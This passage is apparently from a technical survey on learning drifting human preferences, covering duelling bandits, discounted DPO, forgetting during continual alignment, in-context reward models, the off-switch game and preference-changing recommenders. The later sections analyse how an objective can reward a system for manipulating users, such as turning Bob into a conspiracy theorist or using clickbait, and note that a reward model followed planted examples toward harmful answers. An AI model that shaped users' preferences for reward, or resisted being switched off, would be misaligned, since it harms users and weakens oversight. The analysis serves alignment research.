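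One of their methods reserves a fixed share of rounds for such checks and keeps a window of recent results for every pair. It splits each window in half, counts how often one option won in each half, and starts over if the counts differ by more than a threshold. Suppose the window holds 40 results, half from before the raters' change and half from after. The detailed answer should win about 14.6 comparisons in the first half and 5.4 in the second. An alarm that goes off at a difference of 7 would catch the change about 84 per cent of the time. It would also go off about 2 per cent of the time when nothing had changed, so a learner that checks constantly needs a higher threshold.

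Such an alarm can miss slow drift entirely. If the same reversal took place evenly over 1,000 comparisons of the pair, the two halves of the window would differ by only about 0.2 wins on average. The method also needs many comparisons of each pair. Ten options make 45 pairs, so filling every window would take 1,800 comparisons. A chatbot's users rarely ask the same question twice, so a developer would have to monitor something broader, such as how often users prefer the longer answer.

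Another of Kolpaczki and colleagues' methods needs no separate checks. In each match, the current favourite is compared repeatedly with one challenger, and the first to reach a set number of wins becomes or remains the favourite. The longer an option has been the favourite, the more wins each match requires, which makes it less likely to be replaced by chance. When it loses, the required number drops back to its starting value. For options as far apart as the two answers, the target would be 13 wins at first and 31 by the favourite's tenth match. The method doesn't require an estimate of how many changes will occur, but it does require the size of the smallest gap between the best option and any other.

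The theory of duelling bandits also shows what it costs to follow a moving preference. A learner's *regret* is the total amount by which its choices fall short of the best option at each moment. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, study K options over T rounds. Ignoring logarithms, they prove regret bounds of

√(S·K·T) for S switches
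V^(1/3)·K^(1/3)·T^(2/3) for a total variation of V

V is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change in any pair's preference probability from one round to the next. The paper also proves that no algorithm can achieve better rates. Its algorithm gives every option a small share of the total weight in each round, so an option that has long been unpopular can recover quickly if tastes change.

If the learner doesn't know the number of switches in advance, Saha and Gupta's bound for switches grows to S·√(K·T), which is four times as large for 16 switches. *ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) removed most of this increase with an algorithm that doesn't need to know the number. Its bound depends only on how many times the option that beats all the others changes, so reshuffling among the less popular options does not affect it.

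A learner cannot ignore every small change in this way. *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (2023) constructs a case with three options in which the ranking reverses at random from round to round. The middle option is always very close to the best, so it is a safe choice. But every comparison looks like a fair coin toss, so the learner cannot tell which option is safe. The case depends on an unusual combination of one large gap between the top and bottom options and two tiny gaps in between. A Bradley–Terry model rules this out because the two small gaps would have to add up to the large one.

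### Experiments on a language model

Son and colleagues tested non-stationary DPO on Llama-2-7b, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They added the drift to existing data. In each experiment, they measured how often the trained policy's implicit reward ranked two answers correctly by the standards of the final date.

To test gradual change, Son and colleagues used survey questions on global issues, with the answers given in different countries. The labels followed opinion in the United States for the first 33 of 100 time steps, a blend of two countries' opinions for the next 34, and opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil for the last 33. With λ = 0.95, non-stationary DPO ranked more than 60 per cent of unseen pairs correctly, compared with about 55 per cent for ordinary DPO. Part of the remaining error probably comes from the labels, which the researchers drew at random from probabilities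 based on the survey.

They also added the time step to each prompt and trained with ordinary DPO, hoping the model would learn how opinions depended on the date. This made no meaningful difference. One likely reason is that the model had to learn from 10,000 comparisons how the time step should change its preferences, then apply that pattern to a time step that wasn't in the training data. The weighted loss avoids this because it builds in the assumption that recent labels matter most.

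To simulate a sudden change, Son and colleagues labelled a general set of answers with one reward model up to a certain date and with a different one afterwards. They also varied the share of training pairs that the two models ranked differently. When this share was 70 per cent or less, discounting did about as well as ordinary DPO. When it was high and the change came late, ordinary DPO mostly learned the old labels. Across these tests and a similar set on harmlessness, discounting beat ordinary DPO by up to 20 percentage points. They also found that discounting did not reduce accuracy on data with no drift.

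The harmlessness tests switched from labels based on helpfulness to labels based on safety. Son and colleagues used the date of this change to set the forgetting factor. For a change at step 81, their formula gives a factor of about 0.76. A developer who knew the date could instead discard all earlier comparisons, but Son and colleagues did not test this against discounting on the language model. They compared discounting with sliding windows only in the artificial test.

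In another experiment, the labels shifted gradually from helpfulness to safety, and discounting beat ordinary DPO by more than 10 points. The published formula for this shift appears to contain a misprint. As written, it would make the labels jump to safety at step 33, drift back to helpfulness, and jump to safety again at step 66.

These experiments show that the weighted loss works when newer labels are better evidence about the present. They don't show how often this is true of real feedback, because Son and colleagues chose the size and timing of every change. They also measured only how well the policy ranks answers, not the quality of the answers it writes.

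### Forgetting only what is out of date

A comparison's age is a crude measure of whether it still applies. A user who once wanted short answers and now wants detailed ones probably still wants them to be accurate. Discounting all her old comparisons weakens the evidence about accuracy as well as length, and the learner must then relearn that she cares about accuracy.

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) tries to forget selectively. It chooses among answers from several language models and learns from the user's score for the chosen answer. It tracks how much evidence it has for each direction in feature space. Normally, uncertainty in a direction can only fall as data accumulate, so the program eventually stops trying alternatives there. PEARL raises the uncertainty again when a prediction is further from the user's score than usual for that user, but only in the direction of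 the answer that caused the error. The increase is proportional to the square of the error, and the uncertainty never rises above its initial level.

They tested PEARL on ratings that 1,500 people gave to answers from 21 language models, and simulated a change by reversing some users' preferences. PEARL did 3 to 10 percentage points better than sliding windows and discounting. It did 4 points better than a program that always picked the answer with the highest predicted score, and about as well when preferences were stable. However, the simulation left many preferences unchanged, which is the situation PEARL is designed for. Its rule for raising uncertainty also fired in about 40 per cent of interactions, so it must often respond to errors no larger than ordinary noise would produce.

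Selective forgetting still doesn't protect a commitment a person meant to last. Discounting would gradually reduce the weight of Alice's instruction to refuse her unhealthy food because it was older than her request for fast food. PEARL would treat the later request as a surprising error about the preference she had tried to protect, and would lower its confidence in that preference. Both methods need another signal that marks a preference as lasting. A later section discusses whether the latest preference should take priority.

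Facts can also go out of date without any change in preferences. The plain-language summary of *Right Now, Wrong Then* gives the example of a question about how well language models solve mathematics problems. The answer was different in 2020 than in 2025, so someone who wanted an accurate answer in both years would prefer a different reply in each. Discounting old comparisons would help here, but it would also discount equally old comparisons about facts that have not changed.

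### Votes with real dates

Dated feedback from real users suggests that a developer should first find out what kind of judgement has changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed language models. Voters can prefer either answer, declare a tie or say that both are bad. The study used only models whose versions stayed fixed between May 2023 and August 2024, so model updates could not explain a change in the votes.

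For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1 per cent. It rose for all fourteen pairs that received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent on average. The trend remained after controls for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts. Changes in who was voting could not fully explain it either, because the share still rose by 1.90 points a month when Chen and colleagues compared votes by the same voter, among voters seen over at least a month. However, they identified voters by network address, so some identifiers may cover more than one person.

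People's preferences between answers changed much less. In 2024, when people cast most of the votes, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner had a trend of 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13. The share fell by up to 9 points during 2023, but that estimate is based on far fewer votes on a small set of early models.

The Bradley–Terry model helps explain the difference. A voter says that both answers are bad when neither reaches her standard, but her choice between them depends only on which is better. If she raises her standard, she will reject more pairs, but the difference between the rewards in each pair stays the same. DPO trains on these differences, so higher standards alone would be no reason to discount old comparisons. In the example with λ = 0.95, discounting would reduce 100 weeks of useful data to the equivalent of 39 weeks.

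Old labels of "acceptable" and "unacceptable" are different, because their meaning has changed. Chen and colleagues show that developers can correct for this without discarding data. For each of 18 models, they estimated the monthly drift from votes on other pairs and subtracted it. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A developer could make the same correction by keeping a few fixed models or answers in every round of labelling. The correction removes only changes that affect all the models alike. If users' needs have really grown, a developer may also want to know how satisfied users are by today's standards.

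The Arena data do not rule out drift in what people prefer. The public log contains no prompts or answers, and the stronger model's overall share could stay level while some voters came to prefer longer answers and others shorter ones. Chen and colleagues also did not train a reward model on the votes, so they did not test whether discounting would improve its predictions.

The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues offers a more direct way to test this, since the same people answered in several sessions. A researcher could train on each person's earlier sessions with several forgetting factors and see which factor gives the best predictions for the last session. Keswani and colleagues did not try this, but they expect the answer to depend on why a person's choices changed. They suggest that giving recent choices more weight could suit people whose moral views have developed. For people whose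 answers merely fluctuate, they recommend methods designed for noisy labels, since the latest answer is no more reliable than earlier ones.

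## Updating a learned objective after deployment

Timestamped comparisons help developers fit people's current preferences, but those preferences can change after deployment. Developers can retrain the system at intervals or let it adapt to recent examples without retraining. They can also design it to stay uncertain about what people want and to ask them when the answer matters.

### Retraining and forgetting

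Periodic retraining repeats the original training process with new comparisons, which may partly reflect preferences that the system itself produced (see the next section). Starting from scratch each time is expensive, so developers often continue training from the existing weights. This risks *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses earlier abilities because new training changes the weights they depend on.

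Training a reward model on new comparisons can erase what it learned earlier, even if it has only two weights. Suppose it gives accuracy a weight of 2 and brevity a weight of −1, and users then come to like brief answers. In every new comparison, one answer is a point briefer and a point less accurate than the other, and people choose it 73 per cent of the time. Its reward should therefore be 1 higher than the other answer's, but the current weights make it 3 lower. Each training step lowers the accuracy weight by as much as it raises the brevity weight, so training ends with weights of 0 and 1. The model now fits the new data perfectly but gives no reward for accuracy. If people care about accuracy as much as before, the correct weights are 2 and 3.

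*Replay* mixes old data into the new. Old pairs that differ only in accuracy would hold the first weight at 2, so the second would have to rise to 3. But old pairs that differ in brevity would pull the second weight back towards −1, so replay works best when developers know which old comparisons still hold. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a use of replay in which developers fine-tuned an open language model, Nemotron 3 Super, on a mixture that included some of the model's original training data and answers the unmodified model had written.

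*HPSv3++* (2026) applies a different remedy, *orthogonal gradient descent*, to a reward model for generated images. This method removes the part of each new training step that lies along the gradients of earlier data. In the example, if the earlier data concerned only accuracy, the accuracy weight would stay the same and the brevity weight could rise to 3.

In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured forgetting in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on six preference datasets, one after another, covering instructions, helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. *Backward transfer* is the average change in score on the earlier datasets, from the end of training on each one to the end of the whole sequence.

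| Method | Backward transfer | Final average score |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset after another | −13.4 | 22.3 |
| Penalty on changing important weights | −8.8 | 26.1 |
| Replay | −4.5 | 32.2 |
| LifeAlign | +0.9 | 37.7 |
| All six datasets at once | – | 38.0 |

LifeAlign adds two steps to replay. The first is a loss that puts less pressure on pairs the model already ranks correctly. The second, applied after each dataset, filters out minor changes to the weights and halves the part of the remaining change that lies along the directions of earlier updates. The second step contributed more. When another language model rated the answers, backward transfer was −7.0 with replay alone, −4.5 with the new loss added, and about zero with the second step added instead.

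A system can avoid forgetting by learning very little, so a good backward transfer score is not enough on its own. One of the other methods that Li and colleagues tested had a backward transfer of +1.9 but a final score of only 18.8. The scores are also imperfect, because two of the three measures they are based on count words shared with a reference answer.

Forgetting also depends on how the objectives are related. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on one objective and then on another. They measured the percentage of held-out pairs on which the trained model favoured the preferred answer more strongly than the original model did, so 50 per cent means no overall change.

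| First objective, then second | First objective, before second stage | After second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| Coherence, then verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness (dataset with a stronger safety signal) | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| Following instructions, then honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% |

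In the first row, the average margin in favour of the helpful answer fell by 69 per cent. In the last row, training on honesty improved instruction-following, probably because the two datasets reward similar answers.

Bhandari and colleagues also checked whether the second objective pushed the weights directly against the first. The gradients of the two objectives were almost at right angles in every case. Bhandari and colleagues take this as evidence for a less direct cause, such as drift in the weights, though they call the result suggestive. The evidence is weak because the model had 84 million adjustable weights, and in a space that large, unrelated directions are also nearly at right angles.

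The training method also affects how much a model forgets. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than training on written answers, mainly because the model learns from answers it has produced itself. But Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, found that models trained with standard reinforcement learning still forgot earlier tasks on a more varied set of problems involving images and text.

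They trace this to the usual KL penalty, which compares the new policy with the old one only on prompts from the current task. If developers retrain a chatbot on programming questions, the penalty does not measure changes in how the chatbot answers medical ones. Luo and colleagues instead penalise changes in behaviour on earlier tasks, without storing the old data, and report consistently less forgetting.

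A policy can also forget an objective that the reward model still represents. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) studies an agent that learns tasks in sequence, with replay, and predicts its own rewards. In three runs, the reward predictor kept 99 to 106 per cent of its ability to distinguish success from failure on a task that the policy always forgot. The predictor could therefore help retrain the policy. Without replay, new training completely overwrote what the network had learned.

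Developers also need to test for losses in general capability, because an update could preserve every preference and still make the model worse at arithmetic. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) separates agreement with human preferences from general capability, which it measures on unrelated benchmarks.

All these experiments treat forgetting as a failure, but when an objective has changed, some of the old behaviour should be forgotten. *Beyond Static Models*, a survey by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), distinguishes forgetting an earlier norm from a conflict between two norms, and finds that most methods address only forgetting. LifeAlign, for example, halves the part of a weight change that lies along the direction of an earlier update, but that part may be the change needed when users reverse a preference. According to the survey,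 no dedicated benchmark tests such conflicts.

### Adapting from recent examples

A system can avoid this kind of forgetting if its weights never change. Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in their prompt, an ability called *in-context learning*. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) applies this to reward models. The model reads several comparisons made by one kind of person, then predicts that person's choice on a new pair. If the person's preferences change, newer examples can replace the old ones.

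In their setting, each answer has known features, and a person's reward is a weighted sum of them with weights θ. Let d be the difference in features between the two answers in a pair, and let z be +1 if she chose the second answer and −1 if she chose the first. Sun and colleagues analyse a simplified transformer (the type of network behind language models) with one layer and linear attention. It averages the examples into a summary and predicts the reward gap on the new pair:

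m = average of z·d
predicted gap = mᵀ U d_new

Training on many kinds of people sets the matrix U, which then stays fixed. With unlimited examples, the summary approaches

m(θ) = E[tanh(θ·d/2)·d]

The tanh function flattens as its input grows, so doubling a strong preference barely changes m. A fixed matrix U therefore cannot recover θ from m accurately for everyone. Suppose there is one feature and d is always 1 or −1. A person with θ = 1 produces m = 0.46, and one with θ = 4 produces m = 0.96. If U is right for the first person, it multiplies m by 2.16, which gives an estimate of 2.1 for the second person instead of 4.

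This can reverse a ranking when there are several features. Suppose a woman gives accuracy a weight of 4 and brevity a weight of 1, but the model infers weights of 2.1 and 1. She would prefer an answer that is 1 point more accurate and 3 points less brief, because its reward is 4 − 3 = 1 higher. With the inferred weights, the difference is 2.1 − 3 = −0.9, so the model ranks that answer lower.

### Are choices alone enough?

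Sun and colleagues prove that, when adapting to unseen people from binary choices, the one-layer model fails for some people under some distributions of features. Their conclusion is broader than this theorem, since they say such adaptation is fundamentally impossible even with expressive transformers and unlimited data.

The choices themselves contain the missing information. In the example with one feature, θ = log((1 + m)/(1 − m)), which gives 4 when m = 0.96 (before rounding). A decoder that could calculate this logarithm would make no error. The same is true with many features, provided that they are *full-rank*, meaning that no combination of them stays constant across all the pairs. If θ changes by a small amount u, the change in m satisfies

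u·(change in m) ≈ ½·E[(u·d)² / cosh²(θ·d/2)]

The right-hand side is always positive when the features are full-rank. As θ moves in a straight line from one person's weights to another's, the component of m in that direction therefore keeps increasing, and m cannot return to its starting value. Two people with different weights therefore produce different summaries, so an unlimited number of choices determines θ.

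Sun and colleagues assume full-rank features in their analysis of training. They argue that a binary choice shows only which answer is better. This is true of a single choice, but the frequency of choices across many pairs also shows how much better, as Skalse and colleagues proved for noisy comparisons. The limit comes from the decoder, and fitting an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to the same examples would avoid it.

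### Response times

Sun and colleagues overcome the decoder's limit by recording how long each choice takes. They use the *drift–diffusion model* from psychology, in which evidence for one option builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold. People therefore decide faster when the reward gap g is large. With suitable units,

average z = tanh(g/2)
average time = tanh(g/2) / (2g)

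Dividing the average value of z by the average time cancels the tanh and leaves 2g, where g is the gap. For a gap of 1, the average z is 0.46 and the average time is 0.23, so the ratio is 2. For a gap of 4, the averages are 0.96 and 0.12, so the ratio is 8. Because the ratio is linear in the person's weights, a fixed matrix can decode it.

The proof requires many people with the same reward function to answer each question, because it divides an average choice by an average time. With that much data, developers wouldn't need the times, because they could use the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate the gap from the share of people who chose each answer. Times can still help in smaller samples. If all ten people choose the same answer, developers can't tell from the choices whether the gap is 4 or 8, but they might be able to tell from how quickly people answered.

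In a simulation with preferences unlike those in training, using response times raised the one-layer model's accuracy from 78 to 89 per cent and that of GPT-2, a small language model, from 69 to 88 per cent. On preferences similar to those in training, accuracy fell slightly for GPT-2 and by 6 percentage points for the one-layer model.

Sun and colleagues also used records of 42 people choosing between risky pairs of foods. For people left out of training, GPT-2's accuracy was:

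| Examples in the prompt | Choices only | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The choices-only model also improved with more examples, so it was adapting to some extent. The theorem does not explain why it did worse, because GPT-2 is not a linear decoder. The model may have learned a shortcut that worked for the people in its training data. Training it on a wider range of preferences would test this.

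Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times can be hard to collect. Response times may also be harder to interpret when people compare chatbot answers than when they choose between snacks, since the time someone takes to compare two long answers depends heavily on how fast they read.

### A reward model that follows its examples

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes a way to adapt a reward model using choices alone. For each new pair of answers, the model outputs a distribution over the probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other. The distribution has a mean μ, which follows the Bradley–Terry formula, and a concentration τ, which represents the strength of the evidence. With μ = 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.12 if τ = 10 and 0.04 if τ = 100. During training, a penalty keeps the distribution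 close to uniform but weakens as the number of examples grows.

On a general benchmark, the model's accuracy rose from 60.5 per cent with one example to 70.8 per cent with 64. A conventional reward model scored 70.2 per cent without any examples, so the model's advantage is more its flexibility than its accuracy. When Hong and colleagues reversed the labels in the examples, the model increasingly followed the reversed preferences, doing so up to 89 per cent of the time. When they reversed only a fraction of the labels, the share of its judgements that switched was close to that fraction, differing by an average of 7.6 percentage points with 64 examples.

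This is practical evidence that binary choices can be enough, although reversing familiar standards may be easier than inferring unfamiliar ones. It also shows a danger, because whoever selects the examples effectively chooses the objective. The reversed examples favoured harmful or dishonest answers, and the model followed them.

The confidence score does not solve the problem of outdated examples. If μ and τ could take any value for each training pair, the best τ would depend only on the number of examples. With Hong and colleagues' settings, the best τ would be 12 for one example and 162 for sixteen. Sixteen examples from before a change would therefore justify as much confidence as sixteen from after it. Someone must still decide how far back the examples should go, the same choice as setting the length of a sliding window. Neither Hong's team nor Sun's tested its model on one person's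 preferences as they changed over months.

### Staying uncertain about the objective

Retraining and adaptation both produce a new estimate of what people want, but the system may then treat that estimate as certain. An *assistance game* makes the uncertainty part of the system's goal. A person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward, but the robot is uncertain what that reward is and treats her actions as evidence about it.

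Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use this approach to ask when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action with value U to the person. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for her to allow or block it. If she allows the action only when U is positive, the advantage of waiting is

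E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose an assistant thinks cancelling a meeting has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. Cancelling immediately is worth 4 on average, while asking first is worth 8, because the user will stop the cancellation if it would be harmful.

If the person decides perfectly, the advantage of waiting is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, and it shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain. With a fixed objective, a robot that keeps learning gradually loses its reason to ask. If the objective can change and the robot's model allows for this, some uncertainty should always remain.

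### How much uncertainty should remain

A simple filter shows how much. Suppose one number represents what a person wants. At every step it drifts by a random amount with variance 0.01, and the system then observes it with noise of variance 1. If v is the system's uncertainty (the variance of its estimate) after one observation, drift raises it to v + 0.01 before the next. The new observation then reduces it to

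(v + 0.01) / (v + 0.01 + 1)

The uncertainty v stops changing at 0.095. More observations cannot reduce it, because drift adds uncertainty as fast as they remove it. If the observations stop for 50 steps, v rises to 0.595, so an assistant that has been idle for a while should ask more questions.

A system that assumes a fixed objective gives all observations equal weight in its average. The variance it calculates for its estimate is 1/n after n observations, which is 0.01 after 100 and 0.001 after 1,000. The table compares the two systems after 100 observations of the same drifting objective. In the last two rows, each system estimates an action's value at 0.2 and can ask someone who always answers correctly.

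| | Allows for drift | Assumes a fixed objective |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the newest observation | 0.095 | 0.01 |
| Typical error, as the system calculates it | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Actual typical error | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Calculated chance that the action is harmful | 26% | 2% |
| Calculated value of asking first | 0.048 | 0.0008 |

The second system's real chance of causing harm is about 37 per cent, and asking would be worth about 0.15. If the penalty for asking is 0.01, the first system will ask and the second will act without asking, even though the second would benefit more from asking. More data would make this worse. After 1,000 observations, the second system would calculate a typical error of 0.03 when the actual figure was 1.8.

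The first system in effect uses a forgetting factor of about 0.905, because each new observation reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 9.5 per cent. This is possible only because its model includes the correct rate of drift. A system that underestimated the rate would also be overconfident, but less so.

### What asking costs

Asking people questions takes their time, and if they answer carelessly, the result can be worse than if they hadn't been asked. Suppose a robot is certain that an action is worth 1, but the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and would allow it only 73 per cent of the time. Waiting for permission would be worth 0.73, so the robot would act without it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of the objective has reason to defer only to a perfectly rational person.

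Uncertainty does not always prevent this. With the same person answering, the system that allows for drift would value asking about the action in the table at 0.13 and acting immediately at 0.20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how the robot's uncertainty compares with the person's reliability.

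*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the opposite problem, in which a robot is so uncertain that it asks too often to be of much use. Asking less often can be a reasonable compromise. If the system in the filter example makes one observation every ten steps instead of every step, it needs a tenth as many answers, and its typical error just after an observation rises from 0.31 to 0.52.

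The off-switch game also assumes that the person's decision reflects the objective the robot should serve. If Alice's assistant asks her late at night whether to order fast food, her answer will reflect what she wants at that moment. That answer doesn't settle whether her earlier instruction should take priority.

### Helping someone who is still finding out

People may also be unable to answer because they don't yet know what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who repeatedly requests one of several options, while a robot chooses which option she gets. She experiences the reward, but the robot sees only her requests.

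Suppose a woman gets a bad cup of coffee at a new café that she would, on average, like more than her usual one. If she always requests whichever café has been better so far, she may never ask for the new one again. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can then keep her at the usual café for good if it treats her requests as noisy signs of a settled preference and always picks the café she has requested most. The robot mistakes her early bad luck for random error that later requests will correct.

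A better robot occasionally gives her each of the options she didn't request. Chan and colleagues prove that this robot eventually finds the best option if she most often requests the one with the highest average reward so far. It can explore less and less over time because the true rewards are fixed and only her knowledge changes. If her tastes could also change, the robot would have to keep exploring, and she would have to keep accepting some options she didn't request.

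People who choose worse on their own can be easier to help than people who choose better. Someone who repeats an option after a good result and switches after a bad one never settles on the best option. But when each result is either good or bad, a robot helping her can infer the last result from her next request. Chan and colleagues prove that the robot can do as well as an ideal learner that observes the rewards directly.

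### Judging advice after acting on it

People can often judge a chatbot's advice better after trying it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose collecting ratings twice, once after a conversation and again after a related event. Their browser extension, BITE, asks for a first rating when a conversation concerns a subject such as travel or shopping. If the user later opens an email that closely matches the conversation, such as a booking confirmation, BITE shows her the exchange again and asks whether her view has changed.

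Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and the participants rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours later. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. Trust was the only one of five measures with a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and that change would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

Chance could also explain some of the decline. If most first ratings were near the top of the five-point scale, random changes would mostly lower them. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were decreases, which fits this explanation. A control group that re-rated the same conversations after the same delay, but without a related event, would help separate the effect of experience from ordinary inconsistency.

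The interviews give clearer examples of what a second rating can add. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy no longer existed. She presumably wanted accurate information all along, so her lower second rating reflects new knowledge rather than preference drift. It is better evidence about the same objective, and a developer should use it to correct the first.

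The trial showed that BITE could collect delayed judgements. Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not use them to train or update a model, so the trial does not show whether such feedback would produce better advice. A direct test would train one reward model on the first ratings and another on the second ratings, then compare how well each predicts what new users think after acting on the advice.

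## When the system changes the preferences it is learning

Retraining, fresh examples and delayed ratings help a system catch up when people's preferences change, but they treat the change as coming from outside the system. Franklin and colleagues describe a loop in which a recommender helps to change the preferences it is learning. A chatbot trained on its users' reactions could do the same.

### A model in which actions change preferences

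Carroll and colleagues describe this situation with a *dynamic-reward MDP*. It has the states and actions of an ordinary MDP and adds a set of reward parameters, θ, which stand for everything about a person that affects her judgement, including her preferences, beliefs and mood. A single transition function covers both the world and the person:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that taking action a in state s, when the person's parameters are θ, leads to state s′ and parameters θ′. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, which can score any step, including steps where the person has different parameters. For example, a man can have a view while sober about what his friends should do when he is drunk.

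In their main example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The two versions of Bob score the actions as follows:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

One plausible objective is to add up the rewards over time, scoring each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. If the recommender always does nothing, it earns 10 per step. If it always shows conspiracy theories, it loses 100 at the first step, while Bob is still his natural self, and gains 100 at every later step. Over two steps the totals are 20 for doing nothing and 0 for influence. Over three steps they are 30 and 100, and over ten steps 100 and 800. At any horizon longer than two steps, the best-scoring policy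 is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he would have objected at the start.

If natural Bob really hates the idea, he could give it a much lower score than −100, but influenced Bob could respond by raising his own score. Over ten steps, a score below −800 would protect natural Bob if influenced Bob's score stayed at 100. If natural Bob says −1,000, influenced Bob needs to raise his score only to 123 to make influence worthwhile again. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and point out that the scores never settle.

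Maximising the sum can even lead the system to choose an action that neither version of the person prefers. In another of their examples, a person's first self scores doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced self scores them at 25 and 20. Both prefer that the system do nothing. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 15, but influencing twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Influence gets the higher total because the second self gives higher scores to everything. This is a sensible reason to choose it only if a point from one self is worth as much as a point from the other, and the data don't establish that.

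Whether a system influenced someone depends on what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with an inaction policy, π₀, under which the system always does nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of her future parameters compared with π₀. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that maximises it influences the person. This definition includes side effects, so a recommender can have an influence incentive even if nothing in its program represents users' preferences. It also requires specifying what inaction would be, which is hard for a news feed that has to show something.

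### How early preferences get locked in

If rewarding future satisfaction is the problem, an obvious remedy is to learn the reward function once, at the start, and never update it on later opinions. The system then gains nothing by changing Bob's verdicts. This works when the developer happens to meet natural Bob, because his reward function favours doing nothing throughout.

Asking Bob what he wants and maximising a reward learned from his answer fails if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer asks. The learned reward then always favours showing him conspiracy theories. If he drifts back to his natural state and no longer wants them, the system shows them again, because its reward still reflects his earlier preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. A more realistic case is their therapy chatbot, which learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses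 some unhealthy patterns of thought. It may keep encouraging these patterns when he would otherwise have begun to question them.

Periodic retraining does not solve the problem by itself, because the system has already affected which version of Bob the developer is likely to ask. Suppose influenced Bob has a 5 per cent chance of recovering at each step, and the recommender brings him back at the step after. He then spends one step in 21 in his natural state. A developer who asks him again at a random moment will find the conspiracy theorist 20 times out of 21, and he will say that the recommender is doing well. Pooling answers from many moments makes the release even less likely, since showing conspiracy theories would score about 90 on average and doing nothing about −95. New feedback helps only if some of it comes from people the system has not influenced, or from times when its influence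 is absent.

A system that always optimises a person's initial reward can still change their preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that maximises his initial reward will push him into poetry. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores every further step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the young Derek would have approved. The initial reward gave the assistant no reason to aim at this change in his preferences, which was a side effect of his becoming a poet.

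### Why neither a long nor a short horizon is safe

The calculations for Bob suggest that a system that plans further ahead will have more reason to influence people. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple class of problems with finitely many states, deterministic actions and two reward functions. One action permanently switches the person from the first reward function to the second. Suppose that some policy earns a higher average reward per step after the switch, scored by the second function, than any policy could earn without the switch, scored by the first. Then for every sufficiently long horizon, every policy that maximises experienced reward will make the switch.

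The proof relies on the loss from switching happening only once, while the gain recurs. If reaching the switch loses 1,000 points in total and the switch then adds 0.1 points per step, the gain makes up for the loss after 10,000 steps. Over shorter horizons it doesn't, so the theorem gives no reason to expect influence at any particular horizon. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he can return to his natural state, but the same arithmetic applies to him.

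Shortening the horizon removes some of these opportunities. A system that counts only today's reward gains nothing from a plan that needs a month of conversations. But other kinds of influence raise the reward immediately, and clickbait is the standard example. Suppose a trusting reader scores an ordinary article at 5 and a misleading headline at 8, but the headline disillusions her and she scores everything after it at 1. A system that considers only one step will choose the headline. One that plans for three steps would get 8 + 1 + 1 = 10 by starting with the headline and 15 by never using it. It does best, with 18, by serving two ordinary articles and then the headline, because losing her trust at the last step doesn't lower any later score.

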